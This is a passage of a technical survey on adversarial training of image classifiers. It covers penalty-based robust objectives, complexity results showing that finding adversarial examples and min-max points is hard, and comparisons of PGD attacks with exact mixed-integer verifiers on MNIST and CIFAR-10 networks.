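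The relaxed objective takes the highest loss among ten candidates for each image and averages it over the images. This average is only a lower bound on its pointwise counterpart, and solving the relaxed problem exactly would not close the gap between them.

A second mismatch is that the theorem treats each candidate's loss as a fixed smooth function of the parameters, but the candidates change with the parameters, because each is the result of an attack on the current network. Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through all the attack steps. If the trainer instead holds the candidates fixed, as in the usual training loop, the objective changes after every update. The MNIST network also contains ReLU units and max pooling, so its loss is not smooth. The theorem explains why the method might work on such a network, but its assumptions do not hold there.

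### A penalty on the size of the perturbation

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, keep the continuous set of perturbations and change the adversary's objective. Their adversary has no fixed radius but pays for distance. With a penalty weight $\gamma$ and half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, training minimizes

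$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta_i}\Big[\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta_i\|_2^2\Big].$$

This is the dual formula for an average budget from the second section, with the penalty weight fixed in advance and no constant term. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Then the loss curves upwards by at most $M$ in any direction, and the penalty reduces this curvature by $\gamma$. If $\gamma>M$, the bracket is strongly concave with $\mu=\gamma-M$, so gradient ascent converges quickly to its unique maximum.

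Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on this objective approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for smooth nonconvex problems, apart from an error caused by the attack. In their bound on the average squared gradient norm, this error is $2L^2\eta/(\gamma-M)$, the square of the gradient-error bound above, and longer training does not reduce it. They describe the effect of approximate maximization as limited, which is true only if $\eta$ is small compared with $\mu/L^2$. With the numbers used above, the error term equals 2.

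The penalty makes the problem concave by discouraging the distant perturbations that make it hard. In the earlier example, the loss is $\delta^2$ between $-1$ and $2$, with the original input at zero, so $M=2$. With $\gamma=3$, the adversary maximizes $-\tfrac12\delta^2$ and chooses $\delta=0$, where the loss is zero, although the pointwise robust loss is 4. With $\gamma=1$, the adversary chooses $\delta=2$, but its objective is convex and the guarantee no longer applies.

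The penalized objective still gives an upper bound on the pointwise one. If every perturbation in the ball costs at most $\rho$, then

$$\text{average robust loss}\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\text{average penalized loss}.$$

Since $\gamma\rho$ does not depend on $\theta$, training minimizes an upper bound on the robust loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. In the example, $\rho=2$ for perturbations of size up to 2, so the bound is 6 and the true value is 4.

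For the perturbation sets common in image classification, the bound is far too loose. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, which gives about 0.37, and used the squared distance without the factor of $1/2$. An $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon=0.3$ contains images at a Euclidean distance of $0.3\times28=8.4$, so $\rho\approx70.6$ and $\gamma\rho\approx26$. A classifier that guesses uniformly among the ten digits has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. A loss bound above $\log2$ implies nothing about the error rate, and $\gamma\rho$ alone stays below $\log2$ only if the Euclidean radius is less than about 1.37. If every pixel changes by the same amount, that is 0.05 per pixel. A smaller $\gamma$ could tighten the bound at large radii, but the inner problem might then no longer be concave.

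Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. Their MNIST network used ELU units, which are smooth enough for the theory, because with ReLU units even the penalized inner problem is NP-hard. After training, the penalized inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. It matched or outperformed FGSM- and PGD-style training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. This fits the theory, because a large budget calls for a small $\gamma$, which makes the method a heuristic like the others.

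### Stationary points and the robust optimum

Even if the loss is smooth, the inner problem is strongly concave, and the attack's error is negligible, the theorems guarantee only parameters at which $\Phi$ is nearly flat. The earlier proof that a small suboptimality gap leaves the model close to the best achievable robust loss assumed a global minimizer, but a flat point can have a loss far above the minimum. Lin and colleagues note that finding the global minimum of $\Phi$ remains NP-hard in general, even when the inner maximization is easy. They are wrong, however, to remark that any stationary point of $\Phi$ "corresponds precisely to a robust classifier", since the robust loss there can be high.

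A network with two weights is a counterexample. Its score is $uv(x+\delta)$, with one training input $x=1$, label $+1$, and $\delta$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The logistic loss is convex in $\delta$, so a worst perturbation always lies at one of the two ends. Maximizing over mixtures of those ends is therefore linear in the mixture weights and gives the same value as the pointwise problem. At $u=v=0$ the gradient is zero whatever the adversary does, so this is a stationary point of $\Phi$. The classifier there gives both labels a probability of one half for every input, and its robust loss is 0.693, compared with 0.011 at $u=v=3$. Gradient descent from a random start would usually get away from zero, which is a saddle, but a method that stopped there would still satisfy every guarantee in the table.

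## Why gradient attacks carry no guarantee without concavity

When the loss is concave in the perturbation, climbing it leads to the maximum. A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to break this link. For $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, let the loss be

$$g(\delta)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-4\delta-3).$$

On the right half of the interval, only the first unit is active, and the loss rises gently to 0.5 at $\delta=1$. Below $-0.75$, only the second is active, and the loss rises steeply to its maximum of 1 at $\delta=-1$. Between $-0.75$ and 0, both units are off and the loss is zero. Gradient ascent can therefore end in three ways, whatever its step size.

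| Starting point | End point | Loss reached | Share of uniform starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $-0.75$ | $-1$ | 1 | 12.5% |
| $-0.75$ to $0$ | does not move | 0 | 37.5% |
| above $0$ | $1$ | 0.5 | 50% |

A single uniformly random start succeeds with probability 0.125, and at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1-0.875^{10}\approx0.74$. An attack that starts from the original input, $\delta=0$, stays there because software normally sets the derivative of a ReLU to 0 at zero. FGSM fails for the same reason. If the network misclassifies whenever the loss exceeds 0.75, every $\delta$ below about $-0.94$ is an adversarial example, but a single random run has a 0.875 probability of finding none of them.

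At $\delta=1$ the loss falls in the only direction the adversary can still move. The same is true at the global maximum, so the two can't be distinguished by their gradients. A flat region is easier to notice because its gradient is zero, and changing the network can sometimes remove it. With leaky units, which multiply negative values by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, the loss rises towards $\delta=-1$ everywhere left of zero. The chance of success from one start then increases from 0.125 to 0.5, but starts in the right half still end at the wrong maximum.

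Restarts work well if a sizable fraction of starting points lead to the maximum, but this fraction can shrink exponentially with the number of pixels. Suppose the loss is the average of $g$ over $d$ pixels. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball each pixel moves independently, so a run reaches the maximum only if every pixel starts below $-0.75$. This has probability $0.125^d$, or about one in a billion for ten pixels.

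With 784 pixels, such runs each end at a loss of about 0.375, with a standard deviation of only 0.012 between runs, although the maximum is 1. Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD on similar agreement between restarts. Such agreement shows that the result hardly depends on the starting point, but the result can still be far from the maximum.

Anyone who knew the formula could solve this example by treating each pixel separately and comparing the two ends of its interval. But complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any attack could exploit the structure of every network in a similar way.

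### Finding an adversarial example

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm always answers it in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. A standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or".

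Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of a given input. The problem is in NP because the adversarial example is a certificate. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital images do, so one can write the example down and run the network on it. To prove hardness, they turn any 3SAT formula into a network.

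1. Let the original input be $(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)$, with one coordinate per variable, and let the radius be $\tfrac12$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The adversary can then reach every point of the cube $[0,1]^n$.
2. Read a coordinate above $\tfrac12$ as true and any other as false. Two ReLU units can do this, since $(\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\mu))/\mu$ is 0 for $z\le0$ and 1 for $z\ge\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest possible difference between two inputs.
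3. Build "and", "or" and "not" from such thresholds, and combine them to evaluate the formula.
4. Let the network answer class 1 if the formula is true and the input differs from the original one. Otherwise it answers class 0.

The original input is in class 0, so an adversarial example exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Each threshold is constant except on a ramp of width $\mu$, so the gradient is zero at almost every starting point, a more extreme case of the flat region in the toy example.

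PGD with a polynomial number of steps and restarts is a polynomial-time algorithm. If it found an adversarial example with high probability whenever one exists, it would solve 3SAT with a small chance of error. Unless such an algorithm for 3SAT exists, some networks have adversarial examples that PGD does not reliably find. The same argument applies to any other polynomial-time attack.

Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that one can check quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the toy example. Earlier proofs needed either many hidden layers or more outputs than inputs.

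An approximate maximum might be enough for adversarial training, but guaranteeing one is no easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Allowing the same additive error for every network does not help, because scaling up the last layer's weights can make any positive maximum larger than that error.

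Much of the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm that verifies shallow networks in time polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed. Each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into regions that a solver can check one at a time. In the toy example, cuts at $-0.75$ and $0$ leave three intervals. But for a 784-pixel image, 100 neurons can produce $2^{100}$ regions, or about $10^{30}$. Froese and colleagues show that this dependence on input dimension is probably unavoidable, because under a standard conjecture the exponent on the network's size in the running time must grow with the input dimension, even for one hidden layer.

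### Finding robust parameters

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems of deciding whether some $y$ makes an easily checked condition hold for every $z$. Robust training has this form, because the goal is to find parameters for which no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such parameters is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete even for a single input. $\Sigma_2^P$ includes NP, and complexity theorists conjecture that it is strictly larger. If they are right, no efficient method could solve every instance of the problem, even with an exact attack that took no time.

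The reduction starts from a formula with two groups of variables and asks whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. The first group becomes the network's parameters, which may only be 0 or 1. The second becomes the input coordinates, in the same cube as before. The network answers class 1 when the formula is true, so a choice of parameters is robust exactly when no setting of the second group makes the formula true. (As printed, the theorem says that valid parameters *imply* robustness, which any invalid choice would satisfy trivially. The proof requires parameters that are both valid and robust.)

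Without the restriction on the parameters, Marro and Lombardi's training problem would be trivial. They do not require accuracy, so a trainer could set all the weights of the last layer to zero and get a constant classifier, which is robust at every input. The theorem therefore shows that robust training is hard for some families of allowed parameters, but not that it is hard for the freely adjustable weights of a standard architecture. The NP-completeness of the attack problem does not depend on such a restriction, because the attacker cannot change the network.

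Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference between the two classes helps explain why attackers so often break new defences. This is possible, but only if the difference appears in the networks people train in practice.

### Constructed networks and trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a fast attack that works on every network, but they don't establish how well PGD does on a particular trained one. Marro and Lombardi's networks evaluate 3SAT formulas, which image classifiers aren't trained to do, and they acknowledge that they chose these networks without considering how likely training is to produce them. In their measurements on small image classifiers, a pool of ordinary attacks came within a few percent of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also cite models for which exact attacks are fast. For classifiers that use the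 sign of a quadratic polynomial, for example, an algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding random noise to a network's parameters leaves exact verification hard. This weakens the objection that hardness depends on finely tuned weights, although a noisy copy of a constructed network may still be nothing like a trained one.

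Adversarial training favours parameters at which the attack does badly, as in the earlier example of a hundred candidate models. An attack that works well on a network early in training may therefore work less well on the finished one.

### Local min-max points

Since nobody can guarantee a global maximum, theorists have also studied a weaker target, the approximate local min-max point. At such a point $(\theta,\delta)$, no small feasible change of $\theta$ lowers the loss by more than a set tolerance, and no small feasible change of $\delta$ raises it by more than that. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that these points always exist for smooth losses on bounded convex sets if the changes considered are small enough relative to the tolerance, but finding one is hard.

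PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, describes a directed graph on $2^N$ nodes with two circuits that compute any node's successor and predecessor. One given node has a successor but no predecessor. The line that starts there must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but following the line can take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

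Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete under joint constraints, where one player's choice can limit the other's. Without relying on any conjecture, they also prove a lower bound for algorithms that can query only the loss's values and gradients. The number of queries these algorithms need can grow exponentially with the dimension, even when the smoothness constants and the inverse of the tolerance grow only polynomially. For plain minimization, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to the smoothness constant divided by the tolerance.

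Adversarial training has product constraints instead, because the perturbation set is the same for all parameters. In *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove PPAD-hardness under joint constraints even for polynomials that are quadratic in the minimizing variables and linear in the maximizing ones. A linear function is concave, and under product constraints the methods of the previous section handle such problems efficiently, so we can learn little about the effect of nonconcavity from the hardness under joint constraints.

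In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that finding approximate local min-max points is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses from a cube and neither player's choice restricts the other's. This settled the case relevant to adversarial training. Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find these points in time polynomial in the inverse of the tolerance. Related proofs make one player imitate the other, but that approach fails here because the players have opposite goals, so the imitated player would try to move away from the imitator.

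Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead represent each node of a logic circuit by the distance between the two players' variables, with a large distance for 1 and a small one for 0. At a local min-max point, the distances may all agree with the circuit, which solves a PPAD-hard problem about circuits. Alternatively, the players' variables may nearly coincide at a node where the circuit requires a 1, and their position then solves another PPAD-hard problem embedded at that node.

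Even a fast algorithm for local min-max points would not solve the pointwise robust counterpart, because such points, like game-stationary ones, ignore the order in which the players move. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give the example

$$f(\theta,\delta)=0.2\,\theta\delta-\cos\delta,\qquad \theta\in[-1,1],\quad \delta\in[-2\pi,2\pi].$$

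The worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where it equals 1 and both $\delta=\pi$ and $\delta=-\pi$ are maximizers. The gradient in $\theta$ is about $0.63$ at one maximizer and $-0.63$ at the other, so neither pair $(\theta,\delta)$ is stationary. A method that looks for stationary pairs will therefore not stop at the robust optimum.

The same function also has a local min-max point at $(\theta,\,\delta)=(-1,\,2.94)$, where the loss is 0.39. With $\delta$ fixed at 2.94, the trainer cannot do better than $\theta=-1$, and with $\theta$ fixed at $-1$, no small change in $\delta$ helps the adversary. But changing $\delta$ to $-3.34$ raises the loss to 1.65, so the robust loss at $\theta=-1$ is at least 1.65, compared with 1 at $\theta=0$.

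### Guarantees for wide and two-layer networks

Most theorems showing that adversarial training works for certain neural networks leave the attack out of the analysis. Mianjy and Arora describe two such results in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. Gao and colleagues (2019) study networks with smooth units and require the networks' width to be exponential in the input dimension. Zhang and colleagues (2020) study ReLU networks and need only polynomial width. Both prove that the loss under the attack used in training becomes small, but Mianjy and Arora note that neither shows how to find an optimal attack.

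In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) prove a stronger result for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For general data distributions, adversarial training can bring the robust error on new data arbitrarily close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Training must stop early, while the weights are still near their initial values and the network is almost linear in them. This near-linearity makes the outer problem of choosing the weights manageable, but Li and Telgarsky assume that the attack solves the inner problem exactly.

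They also partly answer the earlier objection that a model can have a nearly minimal robust loss and still have a high robust error rate. They prove that this cannot happen if we can choose the decision threshold after training. In the earlier example, where the scores vary between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, a threshold of $0.02$ assigns every input the same label and reduces the robust error rate from 100% to 50%, the best possible.

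Mianjy and Arora analyse PGD itself. Their network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a slope $\alpha$, and they train only that layer. Instead of the logistic loss, their attack maximizes $-\log(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin. This function is steepest where the network is confident and correct, and the logistic loss is almost flat there.

Suppose that some perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ makes the network wrong by a normalized margin of at least $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large enough, PGD with enough steps finds a perturbation that gives the wrong label at least about half the probability it has under the first perturbation. That probability is above one half under the first perturbation, so PGD is guaranteed to reach only about a quarter, which may not change the prediction.

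The requirement on $\beta$ is severe. If we scale the output weights so that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change the normalized score by at most $\epsilon$, then $\beta$ must be at least $2(1-\alpha)\epsilon$, which is more than $\epsilon$ when $\alpha<\tfrac12$. The adversary can push an input that far past the decision boundary only if the network already misclassifies it, so for these slopes the theorem covers only misclassified inputs. At $\alpha=1$ the requirement disappears, but then the network is linear, and the worst perturbation has a formula anyway.

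Mianjy and Arora's theorem on the whole training loop also assumes that a hyperplane separates the two classes by a margin larger than $\epsilon$. They acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

### First-order methods with extra structure

Other researchers allow more general losses and look for conditions under which a first-order method still provably converges. One is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition from the previous section, which the toy example violates at $\delta=1$ and throughout the flat region.

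The Minty condition requires a reference pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ that the players' joint gradient step never points away from, at any point. Such a pair must be a global saddle point, and many problems have none. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example $(\theta-\delta)^2$ on the unit square, where the trainer tries to match $\delta$ and the adversary to be far from $\theta$. They also prove that deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard. Weaker versions of the Minty condition still restrict the gradients everywhere relative to one reference pair.

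*A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025) requires the gradient to be large enough relative to the remaining gap to the maximum loss, but only for perturbations whose loss is already close to that maximum. The method starts each attack from the previous perturbation and finds an approximate stationary point of the worst-case loss. The paper's example is the loss $-\theta^2\sin\delta$, where $\theta$ lies between 1 and 2 and the constraints allow $\delta$ from 0 to about 1.93. The maximum is 0, at $\delta=0$. The condition holds for $\delta$ up to $\pi/6$, but it cannot hold everywhere because at $\delta=\pi/2$ the gradient in $\delta$ is zero although the loss is $-\theta^2$.

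Gradient ascent started beyond $\pi/2$ climbs to the wrong end, where the loss is about $-0.93\,\theta^2$. In *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) object that Lu and Wang's approach needs a first perturbation that is already nearly optimal. In the toy example, this means starting below $-0.75$, which random restarts may fail to do.

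Dong and colleagues aim for game stationarity, so their method doesn't need a good starting point. It needs about $\tau^{-2}$ gradient evaluations for tolerance $\tau$, up to logarithmic factors. In the unconstrained case, this guarantee holds if the loss is smooth, satisfies a boundedness condition, and curves up or down in every direction of $\delta$ wherever its gradient in $\delta$ vanishes. A ten-class ReLU image classifier would fail the curvature condition at a stationary point inside the perturbation ball, because its cross-entropy loss curves in at most nine directions there.

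Their guarantee also allows the perturbation to be a local maximum, a saddle point or even a minimum of the inner problem. In their example, the method's conditions hold, but one stationary pair has a loss of 0, although the adversary could reach 12.5 with the same parameters.

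## Comparisons with exact solvers and provable bounds

The hardness theorems don't establish how often PGD fails on the networks that people train, but researchers can measure this for small ReLU networks. A complete verifier is a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Running one alongside a gradient attack therefore shows which images have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

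### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer programme

A mixed-integer linear programme maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLU units, so only those need a special encoding. Let $z$ be the input of a unit and $y=\max(0,z)$ its output, and suppose that $l\le z\le u$ for every allowed perturbation. If $u\le0$, the output is always zero, and if $l\ge0$, it always equals $z$. Units of either kind are called stable, and a linear equation describes them. For an unstable unit, where $l<0<u$, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a switch $a$ and require

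$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $y=0$, and the second then requires $z\le0$. If $a=1$, the second and fourth force $y=z$, and the first requires $z\ge0$. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly.

The $\ell_\infty$ ball and the range of valid pixel values are linear constraints too. Cross-entropy is not linear, so the solver uses the network's scores and checks whether any allowed perturbation raises a wrong class's score above the correct class's. This gives the exact robust error rate, but not the robust cross-entropy. Comparing an attack with such a solver therefore shows how many adversarial examples the attack misses, but does not measure the suboptimality gap in the training loss. Some of the misses may not be due to local maxima, because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy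 does not always cause an error.

The toy network from the previous section, with loss $g(\delta)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-4\delta-3)$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, illustrates the encoding. Both units are unstable, so there are two switches and four cases. With both units off, the loss is 0. With only the first on, the maximum loss is 0.5, and with only the second on, it is 1. The two units cannot both be on. The solver returns 1 at $\delta=-1$, and its answer does not depend on a starting point as a gradient attack's does.

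With $k$ unstable units there are $2^k$ cases, and solvers avoid most of them by branch and bound. They first let each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. Eliminating $a$ leaves

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;y\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. The relaxed adversary has more options than the real one, so its optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If this bound already rules out an adversarial example, the solver stops. Otherwise it fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solves the two smaller relaxations, and drops any case whose bound is too low to matter.

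Interval arithmetic gives a cruder upper bound. It adds the largest value each term could take on its own, ignoring whether the terms can reach those values together. An attack gives a lower bound. The table compares the four values for $g$ and for a second toy network, $h(\delta)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-0.5)$, on the same interval.

| Method | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack from $\delta=0$ | 0 | 0 |
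| Exact solver | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 2 |

For $g$, the relaxation happens to be exact, and it stays exact when the loss is the average of $g$ over 784 pixels, where gradient attacks almost always end near 0.375. For $h$, the relaxation's bound is too high, but branching on the first unit corrects it, giving a bound of 0 with the unit off and 1 with it on.

### What makes a network verifiable

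Solve time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network, and the bounds $l$ and $u$ determine which units are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute these bounds with interval arithmetic, then use a slower linear programme only where the intervals do not settle the sign of $z$. On one convolutional MNIST network, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image at $\epsilon=0.1$. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the ball around one image, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric bound, it rose to about 4,600 seconds.

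On average, only 121 of that network's 4,804 ReLU units were unstable. Its training had minimized an upper bound from a relaxation. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture had 546 unstable units, and the verifier needed 136 seconds per image. PGD training therefore produced a network whose robustness, whatever its level, was much harder to establish.

A wide gap between the proven bounds can be due more to the solver's limits than to the network's behaviour. For another network, trained using a semidefinite relaxation, the verifier proved only that the robust error rate was between 14.4% and 30.8%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero. The error without an attack barely changed, but the bounds narrowed to 15.0% and 18.3%.

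### PGD error and exact error

The table gives results on a few MNIST networks where the verifier resolved all 10,000 test images. The last column shows the share of vulnerable images that PGD failed to break, excluding images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact robust error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
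| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Relaxation-trained, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Relaxation-trained, convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Relaxation-trained, convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Relaxation-trained, convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Only the first row concerns adversarial training, and there PGD came within 0.71 percentage points of the exact error. The other four rows report separate networks, each trained for its own radius on an upper bound from a linear relaxation, without PGD. The gap of nearly ten points at $\epsilon=0.4$ therefore shows that PGD can fail badly on a real trained network, but not how large the gap would be for a PGD-trained network at that radius.

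Even the first row is a mild test, because Tjeng and colleagues trained that network at $\epsilon=0.15$, with 200 attack steps per update, but tested it at 0.1. The PGD-trained convolutional network is closer to ordinary practice, since it was trained and tested at 0.1 with an eight-step training attack. Its error under PGD was 4.10%. With 20 minutes per image, the solver proved only that the true error lies between 4.21% and 7.21%, so PGD may have missed anywhere from about 3% to 43% of the vulnerable images.

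The gap between the error under PGD and the solver's upper bound is even wider at larger radii. One variant of adversarial training adds a penalty on unstable units to make the trained network easier for a solver to check. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lists published results for this variant. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, the error was 3.4% under PGD, and the solver's upper bound was 4.4%. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the figures were 8.0% and 19.3%. The upper bound counts images that the solver could not resolve as errors, so we cannot tell how much of the gap at $\epsilon=0.3$ comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

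### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

Other comparisons measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of fixing a radius. A solver can find this distance by binary search over the radius.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared a gradient attack with an exact solver on a tiny MNIST network with 72 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimizes the distance from the original image plus a penalty for failing to reach the target label. They ran it on ten images, targeting each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 cases. The complete verifier Reluplex then searched for a closer adversarial example in each case.

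In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network, and the distances it found were on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's. For the PGD-trained network, it finished 81 cases, and the average was again 11.6%. In many cases, the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter. If the attack did poorly on an image for one target label, it often did poorly for other labels too. For one image of a nine on the PGD-trained network, the solver's distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's.

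The cause was local minima of the distance problem. Random steps before the gradient search made little difference, but a small step towards the solver's example was enough for the attack to converge to it. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless read the 12% average as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to the best available. I think this is fair for the average, but not for the cases with a 40% gap.

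Their most important result is that PGD training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, on the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks. Because the solver proved these distances, a weak attack cannot explain the gain. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

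The experiment also bears on the worry that adversarial training favours parameters at which the attack does badly. If this effect were strong, the attack should have fallen further short on the trained network, but on the same 35 cases the gap went from 12.3% before PGD training to 11.2% after it. However, Carlini and colleagues tested a different attack from the one used in training, so PGD itself could have fared differently.

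Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale and published the results as a dataset, UG100. They took about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine small networks per dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. A third of the networks had ordinary training, a third had PGD training, and a third had PGD training with the penalty on unstable units. For each image they ran seven attacks, one of which only added uniform noise, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. They then used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to compute the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

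The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% for MNIST and 2.2% for CIFAR-10, or 4.7% and 2.0% with faster settings. The overestimate was less than 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances predicted the true ones with an $R^2$ above 0.99, so a linear correction could remove much of the average error.

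The fast attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, whereas the full run with the strong attacks and the solver took about 45,000 core-hours. The solver still failed to prove the optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Marro and Lombardi left these examples out, and the attacks may have done worse on them. Their pool of attacks is also a much stronger adversary than the single PGD run of a typical training step, so the small averages are better evidence of what attackers can achieve in testing than of the gap during training.

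### Small distance errors and robust accuracy

An average error of a few percent in distance can affect robust accuracy, which depends only on whether each image's distance is below $\epsilon$. At radius $\epsilon$, an attack that always overestimates the distance by a fraction $e$ misses every image whose true distance lies between $\epsilon/(1+e)$ and $\epsilon$. With $e=0.04$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this band runs from about 0.096 to 0.1.

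How much that matters depends on how many images fall in the band, so the same attack, with the same error in distance, can estimate robust accuracy well on one network and poorly on another. If the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the band contains 1.9% of the images. If training has moved half of all images to distances spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.11, the band contains 9.6%, and the attack overstates robust accuracy by 9.6 points.

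Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses do cluster among images whose nearest adversarial example is almost $\epsilon$ away. Using the four relaxation-trained networks in the table above, they grouped vulnerable images by the true distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD almost always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached $\epsilon$. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the ball, adversarial examples probably occupy only a small part of the ball, so fewer starting points lead to one.

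They point out that one could exploit this to build a network that only appears robust, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit. Nobody running ordinary adversarial training intends this, but the training loss does not penalize adversarial examples that PGD fails to find, so training has no direct way to remove them.

### What many restarts can rule out

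Mądry and colleagues had no exact solver for their networks. As evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well, they restarted it 100,000 times on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, each time from a random point in the ball, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered narrowly without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

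The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima.

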